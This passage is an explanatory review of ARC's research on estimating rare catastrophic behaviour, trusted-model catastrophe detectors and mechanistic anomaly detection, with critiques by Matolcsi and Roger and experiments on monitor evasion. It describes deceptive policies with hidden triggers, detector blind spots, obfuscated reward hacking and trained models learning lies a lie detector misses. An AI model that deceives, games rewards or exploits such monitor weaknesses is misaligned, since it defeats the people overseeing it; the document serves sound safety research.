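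$$\frac{100}{2^{100}}\approx 8\times10^{-29}$$

since it has learned about only 100 of the possible inputs. ARC thinks that if the network really does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator would need that explanation before it could say so. The rule seems perverse for ordinary statistics, but it fits the problem of deceptive policies, whose good behaviour on tested inputs says little about the trigger.

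An early version of the conjecture had a loophole, because the "explanation" could just contain the answer. ARC now requires one explanation to help with so many randomly chosen questions about the same network that a list of the answers would not fit in it.

An estimator that was only as good as sampling wouldn't be enough to find rare catastrophes, because it would need about a billion runs' worth of computation to detect a one-in-a-billion failure. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, including those with almost no structure to exploit, will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

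ARC's results so far are mostly for networks with random weights. By late 2025 it had methods for several problems, such as estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of many random planes at once. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer random network is active, so the problem is a simple one related to the three-condition detector.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends this to networks with several layers. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network that alternates between multiplying by weights and applying a simple function such as a ReLU. The method refines the Gaussian calculation by tracking higher-order statistics as well as means and covariances. For a network with n neurons per layer, it is as accurate as sampling but takes about 1/n as long, provided the layers are wide enough.

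On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling required. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N random samples would take. It often took longer to run than sampling, though, because ARC hadn't optimised the code. ARC also trained one network to imitate another using these estimates in place of examples. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

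These gains over sampling, which include gains on small probabilities, don't carry over to trained networks. Training can make complicated patterns that the method ignores very important, such as a deceptive policy's trigger. ARC has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms, but it also concerns random networks.

For trained networks, ARC wants to record each new piece of structure as it forms during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains why inspecting the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network's weights could in principle be just as opaque, but someone who had watched them form might still know what they do. ARC would accept an explanation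 that took as much computation to find as the network took to train, which would double the total computation.

The same account calls this part of the plan half-baked. ARC doesn't yet have a fully understood, non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and the account says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

### Real inputs and signals lost in noise

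David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the approach will become useful. He explains why in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), part of a series on ARC's research.

Developers mostly care about inputs from real users, but nobody has a formula for their distribution. Matolcsi imagines a policy that acts catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three would then occur together in about one in 125 billion prompts if the properties are independent, but in one in 5,000 if they always occur together. The true figure depends on how people write, and studying the policy's internals may not reveal it.

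ARC's answer was that an estimate only has to be as good as what the policy has learned allows. If the policy has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, this should show in its weights, and the estimator should use it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a policy that plans to betray its users, but not for accidental misbehaviour, because a policy probably hasn't learned how often strange prompts will make it misbehave.

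He also found the standard hard to define, even after a year at ARC. It could refer to the probability that a deceptive policy assigns to seeing its trigger. But extracting that probability from an uncooperative policy is like extracting any other hidden belief, and he doesn't see how sending distributions through the network would help.

ARC could set real inputs aside and use the estimate only in training, where the policy would learn to lower it on distributions the adversary proposes. Matolcsi considers this more promising, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be worthwhile. But he expects it to be very hard for the adversary to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the policy might misbehave, as it would have to do, without being able to name any input on which the policy would. Hilton's idea of randomising the details of a news article partly addresses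 this, though each added random detail makes the article less likely to be convincing.

If a trigger is rare enough, the signal becomes too weak for training to use. For example, if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, a distribution that fills in the numbers at random will produce the right ones less than once in 10^300 inputs. Even a perfect estimate would be so close to zero that the training signal would be "lost in the noise", as Matolcsi puts it. Hilton suggests that the adversary could define a distribution indirectly, such as all inputs that a certain code turns into a long string of zeros. A good enough estimator might estimate the probability that the detector fires on this distribution without finding such an input. None of ARC's published methods can do this.

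Matolcsi's biggest worry is that estimation won't work at all on realistic behaviour. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there. He could cite only two ARC results against this worry, a mathematical one in a toy setting and Wu and Hilton's experiment, which he calls a negative result for ARC's own methods. ARC later succeeded with random networks, but that doesn't answer his question about ChatGPT.

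In 2026, somebody who was "back at ARC" posted a detailed reply in the comments on Matolcsi's series. This was almost certainly Christiano, since *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces its writer's return as executive director, and Christiano gives that as his current position.

The reply separates facts about the world from facts about computation. ARC had previously thought that an estimator might have to accept some facts about a network's behaviour without explanation. Matolcsi considered this dangerous, because an estimator that can accept without explanation that a queen is worth nine pawns might accept in the same way that the policy tells the truth. According to the reply, ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, more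 accurately than by playing out many games.

The estimator would still learn about the outside world from data. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that training may have shaped the policy to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. Developers can therefore measure how often people ask for homework help, as long as they don't rely on samples to judge how the policy responds.

This clarifies the problem, but it doesn't show how often untrue prompts are also unkind when the combination is too rare to appear in the data. The reply concedes that combining facts about the world with explanations of the network still has unsolved problems, and that this isn't ARC's main focus. Another ARC researcher had already agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid the issue, and said that one of his most worrying objections was that small estimates get lost in the noise.

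*Returning to ARC* gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The writer thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but sees a less than even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. ARC's leadership and its critic therefore disagree less on this main technical point than their choices of work suggest.

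### Cheap detectors and costly ones

Most of this work assumes that C is a fairly simple function. Commenting on ARC's 2024 proposal, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued that this assumption creates a dilemma.

If the detector is a single pass through a small trusted model, it takes so little compute that developers could run it on every output while the policy is in use, and they wouldn't need to estimate the probability that it fires. Roger thought this kind of monitoring would solve most, but not all, of the problems that ARC's method is meant for.

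Estimation becomes much harder if the detector is more thorough. ARC imagines a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time than the policy, questions the policy about each part of a plan, and runs experiments to check its claims. Such a detector writes out long chains of reasoning and uses other programs. If it has 50 layers and writes 10,000 tokens, an estimator that works layer by layer must follow 500,000 steps, compared with 50 for a single pass. Small errors at each step could make the estimate meaningless.

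Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, argued that estimation is needed even when the detector takes little compute to run. Monitoring can catch a catastrophe and give developers an example to train on, but it doesn't produce a policy that they expect to be safe. Xu also repeated ARC's point that a filter may have no safe action to fall back on, and Roger agreed that suppressing catastrophes in advance would be valuable in such cases. Estimation therefore has a narrower use than ARC's general argument suggests, because many tasks have a safe fallback.

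Xu expected real detectors to be expensive systems that combine neural networks with tools such as Python and the scientific literature. He thought a method that handled any neural network, even in the worst case, would extend to these systems fairly easily. A method that handled only typical networks would not, but he believed it could still reduce risk. When several models work together, some relevant facts are in the words they exchange and others are inside the models. Xu argued that either kind of fact can affect the final answer only if some model processes it, so an estimator could study it in that model.

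Roger wasn't convinced, because a model that reasons in words has to choose one token at each step. A tiny change in its activations can switch that choice and redirect the reasoning. A careful detector will also raise doubts before it dismisses them. To estimate that it almost never fires, the algorithm would have to establish that nearly all of these varied chains of reasoning end in the same harmless verdict, and Roger suspected that nothing in ARC's proposal could do this.

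Xu replied that the gap was probably not so bad, because the algorithm would already need to work with abstract concepts to make estimates for one pass of a large network, and long reasoning would require a similar ability. He also thought it fairly unlikely that everything would work out as ARC hoped. Hilton's experiment with Wu used a detector that checked only one token. He said in 2025 that a method would eventually have to handle long outputs and calls to Python, and agreed that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

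## How reliable the detector must be

An estimator of the kind ARC wants would tell developers how often the detector C fires. This helps only if C fires on real catastrophes and seldom on anything else. Christiano's early model assumed an oracle that made no mistakes, but ARC's 2024 proposal asks for much less. ARC sets two requirements:

1. C has a reasonable chance of catching anything the policy M might do that people would consider a catastrophe.
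2. Developers can find a useful policy that almost never triggers C.

Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, but meeting both at once is difficult. A detector that always returns 1 catches every catastrophe, and one that always returns 0 never flags anything a useful policy does.

The second requirement still allows C to flag many harmless outputs. Suppose C flags every bridge that uses an unfamiliar alloy. If M can design good bridges from familiar alloys, then some useful policy almost never triggers C. These false alarms are tolerable only if plenty of good outputs remain unflagged, as with Redwood's story filter.

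ARC says it doesn't know how to build a detector that meets both requirements. It still gave the problem low priority because it thought researchers were more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a flag than at specifying a catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating. Both problems are unsolved, and ARC cites no experiment to support this judgment. In 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View* described the most neglected part of ARC's agenda as a broader version of the detector problem, which is to find a well-defined function that scores a system's outputs.

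### A weaker model as the judge

ARC's default design for C is an AI system that is weaker than the policy but trusted by developers. In 2025, ARC suggested combining several copies of GPT-5 into a system that carefully investigates whether the policy is doing anything suspicious. A weaker system might miss a stronger policy's tricks, so ARC would give C four advantages. ARC doesn't say which advantages help with which of its two requirements, but they help with each to different degrees, and some make one requirement harder to meet.

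Giving the trusted model more time than the policy would let it examine each part of a proposed action in detail. This mainly helps it catch catastrophes, but a longer search also gives it more chances to find something that looks wrong in a sound design.

The detector could also ask the policy what each part of the action is for and check the answers for inconsistencies. A policy that had hidden a weapon in a factory design would need to invent an innocent purpose for every suspicious component. An honest policy could clear up misunderstandings by answering the same questions, so questioning may reduce false positives as well as false negatives. But honest systems sometimes contradict themselves, and a much more capable policy might give false answers that the detector can't find fault with.

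Where experiments are possible, they should help with both requirements, because the trusted model could check the policy's claims and look for side effects without having to trust the policy. But nobody can safely test a suspected doomsday device at full scale, and a small test may miss a harm that appears only in the full version.

Finally, the trusted model could flag any part of an action that it doesn't understand. This helps most with the first requirement, because the policy can't hide sabotage by making it complicated. But it also makes the second requirement hardest to meet. Developers want a stronger policy for work that the trusted model can't do, and the trusted model is least likely to understand that work.

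Developers could train the policy to propose only designs that the trusted model can follow. The loss in usefulness would depend on how much easier it is to check a design than to invent it. A clever bridge may be simple to verify once somebody has drawn it, but a new drug may depend on biology that the trusted model can't follow, however much computation it uses.

### Why a one-in-a-million chance might be enough

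ARC's phrase "a reasonable chance" doesn't specify how good the detector has to be. In the comments on ARC's proposal, Fabien Roger pointed out that if training against a detector fails because the detector isn't robust, training against an estimate of how often it fires should fail for the same reason. Mark Xu agreed that the detector must be reasonably robust, but thought a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough.

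As a monitor on a finished policy, that detector would be almost worthless, since it could miss 999,999 catastrophes out of a million. ARC wants to use it before then, to tell a deceptive policy from a benign one. The argument that such a weak detector can do this has four premises:

1. A deceptive policy sometimes slips, which means that it attempts a catastrophe during training because it wrongly believes training is over.
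2. C has some chance of flagging the attempt, whatever form it takes.
3. A benign policy triggers C less often than this.
4. Developers can estimate these tiny probabilities well enough to see the difference.

ARC supports the first premise by arguing that even a policy that recognises training with extremely high accuracy will probably make an occasional mistake. This is plausible for a policy that relies on judgement, such as deciding whether a news article is genuine. But the argument fails for the policy that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, because that policy could not mistake an ordinary training input for them.

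ARC supports the third premise with its argument that catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. That is a good reason to expect few real catastrophes from a benign policy, but not to expect few false positives, because those depend on the detector's errors.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not ARC's except for Xu's one in a million, show how much the argument demands. Suppose a deceptive policy slips on one input in a million, and C catches one slip in a million. The probability that a given input produces a slip and that C catches it is

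$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-12}$$

Testing the policy on random inputs would take about 3 trillion runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one such flag. The fourth premise therefore depends on the estimation methods ARC is still trying to develop. ARC doesn't regard such probabilities as absurdly small, and one example in its 2024 proposal gives a probability of 10^−40.

The developers also have to distinguish these flags from false positives. Suppose both policies produce false positives at the same rate, and the benign policy never attempts a catastrophe. The deceptive policy then triggers C slightly more often:

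| False positives per input | Flags per input, benign policy | Flags per input, deceptive policy | Deceptive rate divided by benign rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 trillion | 10^−14 | 1.01 × 10^−12 | 101 |
| One in a trillion | 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−12 | 2 |
| One in a billion | 10^−9 | 1.001 × 10^−9 | 1.001 |

With one false positive per 100 trillion inputs, the developers could tell the policies apart even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of five. With one per billion, each estimate would have to be accurate to within about 0.05%. The developers would also need to know what rate to expect from a benign policy, and they may not have such a policy for comparison.

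A better detector would ease this problem. If C caught one slip in a thousand instead of one in a million, the signal would rise to 10^−9, and the tolerable false positive rate would be a thousand times higher. But if developers achieved this by having C flag everything it couldn't interpret, the actual false positive rate might rise by more than a thousand times.

ARC compares the danger to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, which can make a classifier mistake a picture for almost anything. Similarly, some harmless actions might look catastrophic to the trusted model, and some inputs might lead a benign policy to propose those actions. These inputs could matter even if they are very rare in ordinary use, because the adversary searches for distributions on which the detector is likely to fire. The adversary may find inputs that confuse the detector before it finds any that reveal deception.

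Training can remove some of these false positives, because a benign policy can learn to avoid harmless outputs that look suspicious. The same training might also teach a deceptive policy to make its harmful outputs look less suspicious.

### Catastrophes the detector can never catch

Xu's figure applies to any particular catastrophe, and an average over all catastrophes would not be enough. For example, a policy might be able to cause a disaster by sabotaging any one of a machine's million parts, when the detector has time to test only some of them thoroughly.

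Suppose a design has a million parts and the detector always tests the first 1,000. If faults occurred at random, it would catch one in a thousand. But a policy with this information could sabotage part 1,001 and never trigger the detector. Now suppose the detector instead tests one part, picked at random after it sees the design. It has only a one-in-a-million chance of catching a fault, but the chance is the same for every part, so the policy can't avoid the risk by choosing which part to sabotage. Only the second detector satisfies Xu's condition, although it catches random faults a thousand times less often.

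The example also shows where a one-in-a-million chance could come from. If C always gives the same verdict on the same output, it either catches that output or misses it, and a policy that could predict C's verdicts would choose an output that C misses. C can have a small chance of catching each catastrophic output only if the policy can't predict some of what C does, such as which parts it will test or which questions it will ask.

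ARC recognises that its argument would fail if the policy had identified a blind spot, a kind of catastrophe that the trusted model has no chance of detecting. The probability of a flag is the slip rate multiplied by the chance of detection, so it would be zero however often the policy slipped. Even a policy that attempted this kind of catastrophe on every training input would look benign, so it wouldn't need to recognise when training was over.

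A blind spot does much less damage if the policy doesn't know about it. Suppose half of the deceptive policy's attempts fall into the blind spot by chance, while C catches one in a million of the rest. The signal falls from 10^−12 to 5 × 10^−13, a small change for an estimator that only has to be right to within a large factor. The argument therefore depends on both the detector's weaknesses and how well the policy knows them. A policy much more capable than the trusted model may be able to work out what that model can't understand.

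Blind spots can also come from a gap in scientific knowledge. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of chemicals that make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If the policy has learned about the damage but its overseers haven't, a judge who examines the refrigerator design will find nothing wrong. ARC plans to record what the policy learns during training, and hopes this would let the estimate take such facts into account.

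### Asking why an output looks harmless

ARC's main plan for dealing with an imperfect detector is mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector may classify an output as harmless because it is harmless, or because the policy carefully chose it to look harmless. ARC hopes that an algorithm could distinguish these cases by examining how the policy and the detector produced the verdict.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.) Several cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. In a set of training cases without tampering, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. The procedure is to find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in these cases, then check whether the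 same explanation covers each new case.

The diamond normally looks the same from one video frame to the next because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now that's because the thief built the fake to match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would count as anomalous, since the usual explanation doesn't include someone removing the diamond and replacing it.

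ARC wants to flag only strange processing by the vault's model, which might happen even when the input looks ordinary. Standard anomaly detection instead looks for unusual inputs, which the model might process normally.

In adversarial training, C takes the place of the cameras. ARC's 2025 outline adds an anomaly detector, A, which returns 1 if C returned 0 for an unusual reason. The contest between the policy and the adversary becomes

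$$\min_M\ \max_D\ \mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big]$$

The maximum is 1 if either detector fires, so the policy can avoid a penalty only if C classifies its output as harmless for the usual reason.

If this worked, it would restore a signal in C's blind spots. The policy that fails catastrophically on one input in a million, always in a way C can't recognise, produces no signal with C alone. If A catches one in a thousand of these deceptions, there is a signal on one input in a billion. But A will also have false positives, so a useful policy must now avoid triggering either detector.

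The plan also changes what C has to do, because ARC wants C to be robust enough that the policy can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to. This is a substantial requirement, because A has nothing to find if the policy fools C by accident. If neither the policy nor the overseers know that a chemical destroys the ozone layer, for example, a design that uses it would look harmless to C for the same reason that safe designs do, but would still cause a catastrophe.

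### What counts as the usual reason

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), by Christiano, explores how such a test might work. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across empty space.

Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the rules and can see only two sensors on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. The lower sensor fires 100 steps after the upper one on 0.01% of steps, which is 100 times the rate expected by chance. The scientists train a model to predict the readings and then look inside it for an explanation. They find that the model sometimes forms a five-cell pattern that travels past both sensors if nothing gets in its way.

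When the two sensors next fire 100 steps apart, an algorithm checks whether those events happened inside the model. If they did, a glider caused the readings; otherwise, they were a coincidence or had some other cause.

If an explanation covers too much, the algorithm would miss deception. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the link between the sensors, and a rarer pattern accounts for the rest. If the explanation included both, the algorithm would treat both as normal. Christiano therefore suggests setting a threshold, such as 99.9%, and flagging a new case if any explanation that reaches the threshold doesn't cover that case. An explanation that includes only gliders reaches the threshold, so the algorithm flags the rarer pattern.

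Without further restrictions, this rule flags every new case, because each has some feature that was rare in training, such as an unusual combination of live cells. An explanation that applies only to cases without that feature still covers nearly all the training data but leaves out the new case. The engineering assistant would have the same problem, since every bridge site is unusual in some way. Christiano hopes to exclude such artificial explanations, perhaps by considering only the parts of a single explanation, but he hasn't worked out a rule for doing so.

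Some false positives would probably remain. If a machine in the grid fires a stream of gliders, the algorithm may flag them even though they are real, because the usual explanation includes how gliders normally form. Christiano says this is appropriate for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. He proposes looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which would ignore how the glider formed, but he isn't sure this will work.

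### Novel events and familiar motives

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thinks false alarms could make the method unusable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), another post in his series, he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system guarding the vault builds its own swarm, which shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras show a diamond because there is one, but nothing like this happened in training. He doubts that any rule would classify this rescue as normal and camera tampering as anomalous.

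Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that strange but harmless events would cause false positives, but he expected more of them than the others did and feared that even a slightly different kind of drill would set off an alarm. He acknowledges that this disagreement is hard to settle without an algorithm to test. Another ARC researcher, replying to the first post in the series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false positives among the objections that worried him most. If Matolcsi is right about the drills, a useful guard would trigger A constantly, and ARC's second requirement would fail.

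ARC's proposed answer relies on half-finished tampering, which tends to make sensors contradict each other. Suppose the AI system plans to fool two cameras, and the predictor shows what would happen if the system carried out only half of the plan. One camera might show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the system actually defends the diamond but does only half the work, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. An algorithm could therefore delete parts of a plan and look for contradictory pictures. This test need not flag a battle between nanobot swarms as suspicious.

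Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but doubts that it is enough. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets to check, although he expects a more efficient search could be found. A system could also hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of the hiring process might just mean that nobody got hired. The test can also wrongly flag an honest system. If a thief attacks every camera and the system defends them all, deleting half of its defence leaves some cameras working and others compromised. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution.

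The method has to catch deliberate betrayal as well as tampering. ARC's 2022 post describes a video predictor with a hidden goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately in training because it must to survive, but in use it gives false answers to help start a robot rebellion. ARC hopes to tell the two kinds of answers apart because differences between the predictor's training answers come from its beliefs about the videos, while differences between its later answers come from its strategy.

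Matolcsi objects that a deceptive policy may betray people for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to gain power. A definition of the policy's "usual reason" broad enough to cover both would miss the betrayal, and a narrower one would produce false alarms on harmless new events. Small acts of sabotage during training would make detection harder, because the examples treated as normal would already include some betrayal. ARC's answer could still be right if deciding to lie uses a recognisably different mechanism from deciding to tell the truth, but that depends on how the policy works internally.

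Even a successful detector may leave developers unsure what to do next. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that triggered the alarm. It notes that this could fail if nobody can judge that case properly, which is likely when the policy has found a catastrophe that the overseers don't understand.

### A slow judge and a fast one

ARC often sets aside the question of what counts as anomalous by assuming that developers already have a reliable but slow judge. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains that developers could use a fast, reliable detector as a filter, so ARC supposes only that a trusted model, T, can match a stronger and faster policy if T has enough time to think. ARC thought somebody might build such a judge, but mostly treated it as a step towards methods that don't need one.

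In the simplest case, each question has one safe answer. T can work it out slowly, and developers train the policy M to give the same answer quickly. M might match T's answers throughout training and then give a harmful one in deployment, so the developers want a detector that takes no longer to run than M and fires when M's answer differs from the one T would have given. This gives an exact definition of an anomaly, which the vault example lacked.

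There is some reason to think a fast detector could exist. M has learned to answer the questions as well as T does, so M should contain the information needed to predict T's answer. If M computes that answer but outputs a different one, an algorithm that examined the right part of M might find both.

Matolcsi doesn't see how the slow model would help anyone find that place. As he remembers it, the vague plan was to match parts of M's reasoning with parts of T's. He tests this on chess, with a strong neural network as M and minimax as T. Minimax examines every possible sequence of moves and assumes that each player always chooses the best one. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead already involves nearly 600 trillion sequences.

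M and T often choose the same move. But M can't be examining all the sequences that T searches, and Matolcsi can't imagine which of M's activations would correspond to parts of T's search. An algorithm that relied on such a correspondence couldn't detect when M was about to lose on purpose.

Chess is an extreme case, and a trusted language model might reason more like the policy than minimax does, but Matolcsi thinks realistic cases are similarly hopeless. T might write out a long argument while M answers in a single pass through its network, and it is unclear how to match their steps. If they can search the web or consult people, the reasons they agree depend partly on what they learn that way. He concludes that assuming a slow, reliable detector doesn't help much. That would be unfortunate, because most of ARC's theoretical work relied on that assumption while he was there.

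His argument makes one way of using the slow judge look unpromising, but it doesn't show that a fast detector is impossible. Developers could still run T on a small sample of outputs to measure how often M disagrees with it. Such a sample would probably miss a deceptive policy that disagreed only once in a billion answers, so ARC would still need a better method.

Researchers have done some experimental work on simpler versions of the problem. ARC proposed testing methods on models with planted backdoors, where the algorithm sees each input and has to detect whether the backdoor caused the response. This should be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the input that triggers it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a large variety of detectors on language models trained to behave oddly in certain contexts. The detectors used the models' internal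 features to flag cases that differed from those in training, and worked well on some tasks. The researchers thought such methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses but would probably need to improve before high-stakes use.

ARC hasn't shown that the more ambitious version is possible. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the writer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well. Matolcsi has more hope for anomaly detection than for low-probability estimation. He says in *Low Probability Estimation* that it might at least produce techniques worth using alongside other safety methods, though this would fall far short of fixing every blind spot.

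## When training teaches the policy to evade the detector

A detector C that catches most catastrophes before training may catch very few afterwards. Training changes the policy M in whatever way lowers its penalty. The penalty falls if M stops producing the harmful behaviour, but it also falls if M produces a form of it that C doesn't flag, which is evasion. C returns 0 in both cases, so developers can't tell which has happened from the flag rate alone.

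### Two ways to lower the penalty

A small example with made-up numbers shows when honesty pays. The engineering assistant can propose an honest bridge design, which earns a reward of 0.6, or a harmful one, which earns 1 because it looks cheaper and nobody notices the flaw. The developers subtract a penalty λ each time C fires. If C flags the harmful design with probability p and never flags the honest one, the harmful design earns 1 − λp on average, so honesty wins when

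$$\lambda p > 0.4$$

With a penalty of 1, C has to catch more than 40% of the harmful designs. A heavier penalty can make up for a weaker detector. The penalty has to exceed 40 if C catches 1% of them, and 400,000 if it catches one in a million, the figure Mark Xu thought acceptable.

False positives make the penalty less effective. If C also flags honest designs with probability b, the condition becomes λ(p − b) > 0.4. No penalty is large enough when b is equal to or greater than p, and when b is greater, raising the penalty pushes M towards the harmful design.

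If there is a second harmful design, also worth 1, that C never flags, it earns 1 however large the penalty is, so it always beats the honest design. C's average accuracy then hardly matters. For example, the assistant might know 100 harmful designs, and C might catch 90% of attempts at 99 of them but always miss the last. An assistant that picked among them at random would trigger C about 89% of the time. Once training has moved it to the last design, it never triggers C but does just as much harm.

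The assistant has to come across that design first, because trial-and-error training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. If the policy proposes the unflagged design once in a million outputs and training uses 100,000 outputs, the design has only about a 10% chance of ever coming up. A policy that tries more varied outputs is more likely to find it.

### What the adversary looks for

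The adversary's job is to find failures, but it does not solve this problem in Christiano's game or in ARC's version of it, because it gains only when C fires. A false alarm benefits it as much as a correctly flagged catastrophe, and a catastrophe that C misses counts as a loss, just as a safe output would. In Christiano's game, training would then teach the adversary to stop proposing inputs that lead to catastrophes C misses.

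The search therefore never finds a catastrophe that C misses. If M learns to evade C everywhere, the adversary loses N games in a row and training ends, just as it would if M had become safe.

Under ARC's estimates, the adversary would get some credit for a catastrophe that the detector C flags once in a million tries, but a thousand times more for a harmless output that C wrongly flags once in a thousand tries.

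Redwood's contractors searched for harmful examples that the classifier missed. Searching for a catastrophe detector C's misses in the same way requires a second judge that is more accurate than C. Developers might have such a judge that is too slow to use throughout training, but for plans whose harm no person can recognise, they may have nothing better than C.

Estimating the probability of a flag doesn't remove the problem. Fabien Roger argued in his exchange with Xu that the estimate and the detector must both withstand optimisation. Even if C were perfect, training could lower the estimate without making M safer, for example by spreading the cause of the harm over several features that the estimator wrongly treats as independent. If the estimate were perfect but C were faulty, training would push M towards harmful outputs that C fails to flag.

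### Penalising what a monitor can read

Researchers have seen trained models evade monitors in practice. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acted, and a monitor read this reasoning. Training penalised the model if the reasoning revealed a plan to reward hack, that is, to exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor, a result Cundy and Gleave call "obfuscated reward hacking".

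A written plan is especially easy to change. A model can avoid being flagged by leaving a hack out of its plan but using it anyway, and the task reward still favours the hack.

Rewording an output should be less likely to get it past a monitor that reads the network's activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations, as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a similar evasion problem arose, but developers could prevent it by choosing a suitable weight for the probe's penalty or by keeping the policy close enough to its starting point.

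Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who trained language models to keep a behaviour while lowering the score from a monitor of their internal state. The models could learn to do this, but evasion was the stated goal of the training. The result is therefore evidence that models can learn to evade a monitor, not that they would learn to do so by accident.

### Training on a lie detector's labels

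Cundy and Gleave tested a less direct arrangement, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD), in which the detector only helps people label the training data. They made about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the chief financial officer of an entertainment app asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer is that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive one is that nothing unusual happened. An answer counted as deceptive only if the earlier text directly contradicted it.

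The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to sort the rest. They simulated a cheap labeller who prefers lies unless warned about them, and an expensive one who prefers the truth. The expensive labeller saw an example only if the detector flagged it. A lie the detector missed was worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a flagged lie −1.

These values determined how often the labels favoured each answer. They favoured an unflagged lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for flagged lies, but their formula yields the 12% that Hollinsworth and colleagues report.)

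The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels using two algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them. With DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers and never tries out its own. Three of the trained policies show how different the outcomes were:

| Training algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
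|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the policy was mostly honest when the detector caught a large share of lies, but lying jumped to more than 85% of answers once that share fell below about 75%. Under DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

The rewards alone would not lead one to expect this. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie picked at random is worth

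$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$$

on average, so honesty should win whenever the detector catches more than a third of them. At 57%, a random lie is worth only 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. The policy in the second row lied anyway, because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. A detection rate measured on other people's lies was no guide to how many of the policy's own lies the detector would catch.

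Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms to exploration. A GRPO policy tries several answers to each question and learns which ones the reward model scores highly. A DPO policy is trained on one fixed pair of answers for each question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes a successful lie. A more powerful reward model copies the detector's labels more accurately, including its mistakes, and Cundy and Gleave found that it generally made GRPO policies lie more at the same detection rate.

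The third influence was KL regularisation, a penalty on how far the policy moves from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, policies trained with a low penalty gave unflagged lies in around 90% of their answers, while a high enough penalty brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the data then contained too few unflagged lies for the reward model to learn to score them highly.

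The detector always read the original model's activations, even when it judged answers from the trained policy. This probably made evasion harder, because the policy couldn't escape detection by changing how it represented a lie internally and had to change the text instead. Many of the lies the detector missed still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold than the one used in training would have caught more of them but produced more false positives.

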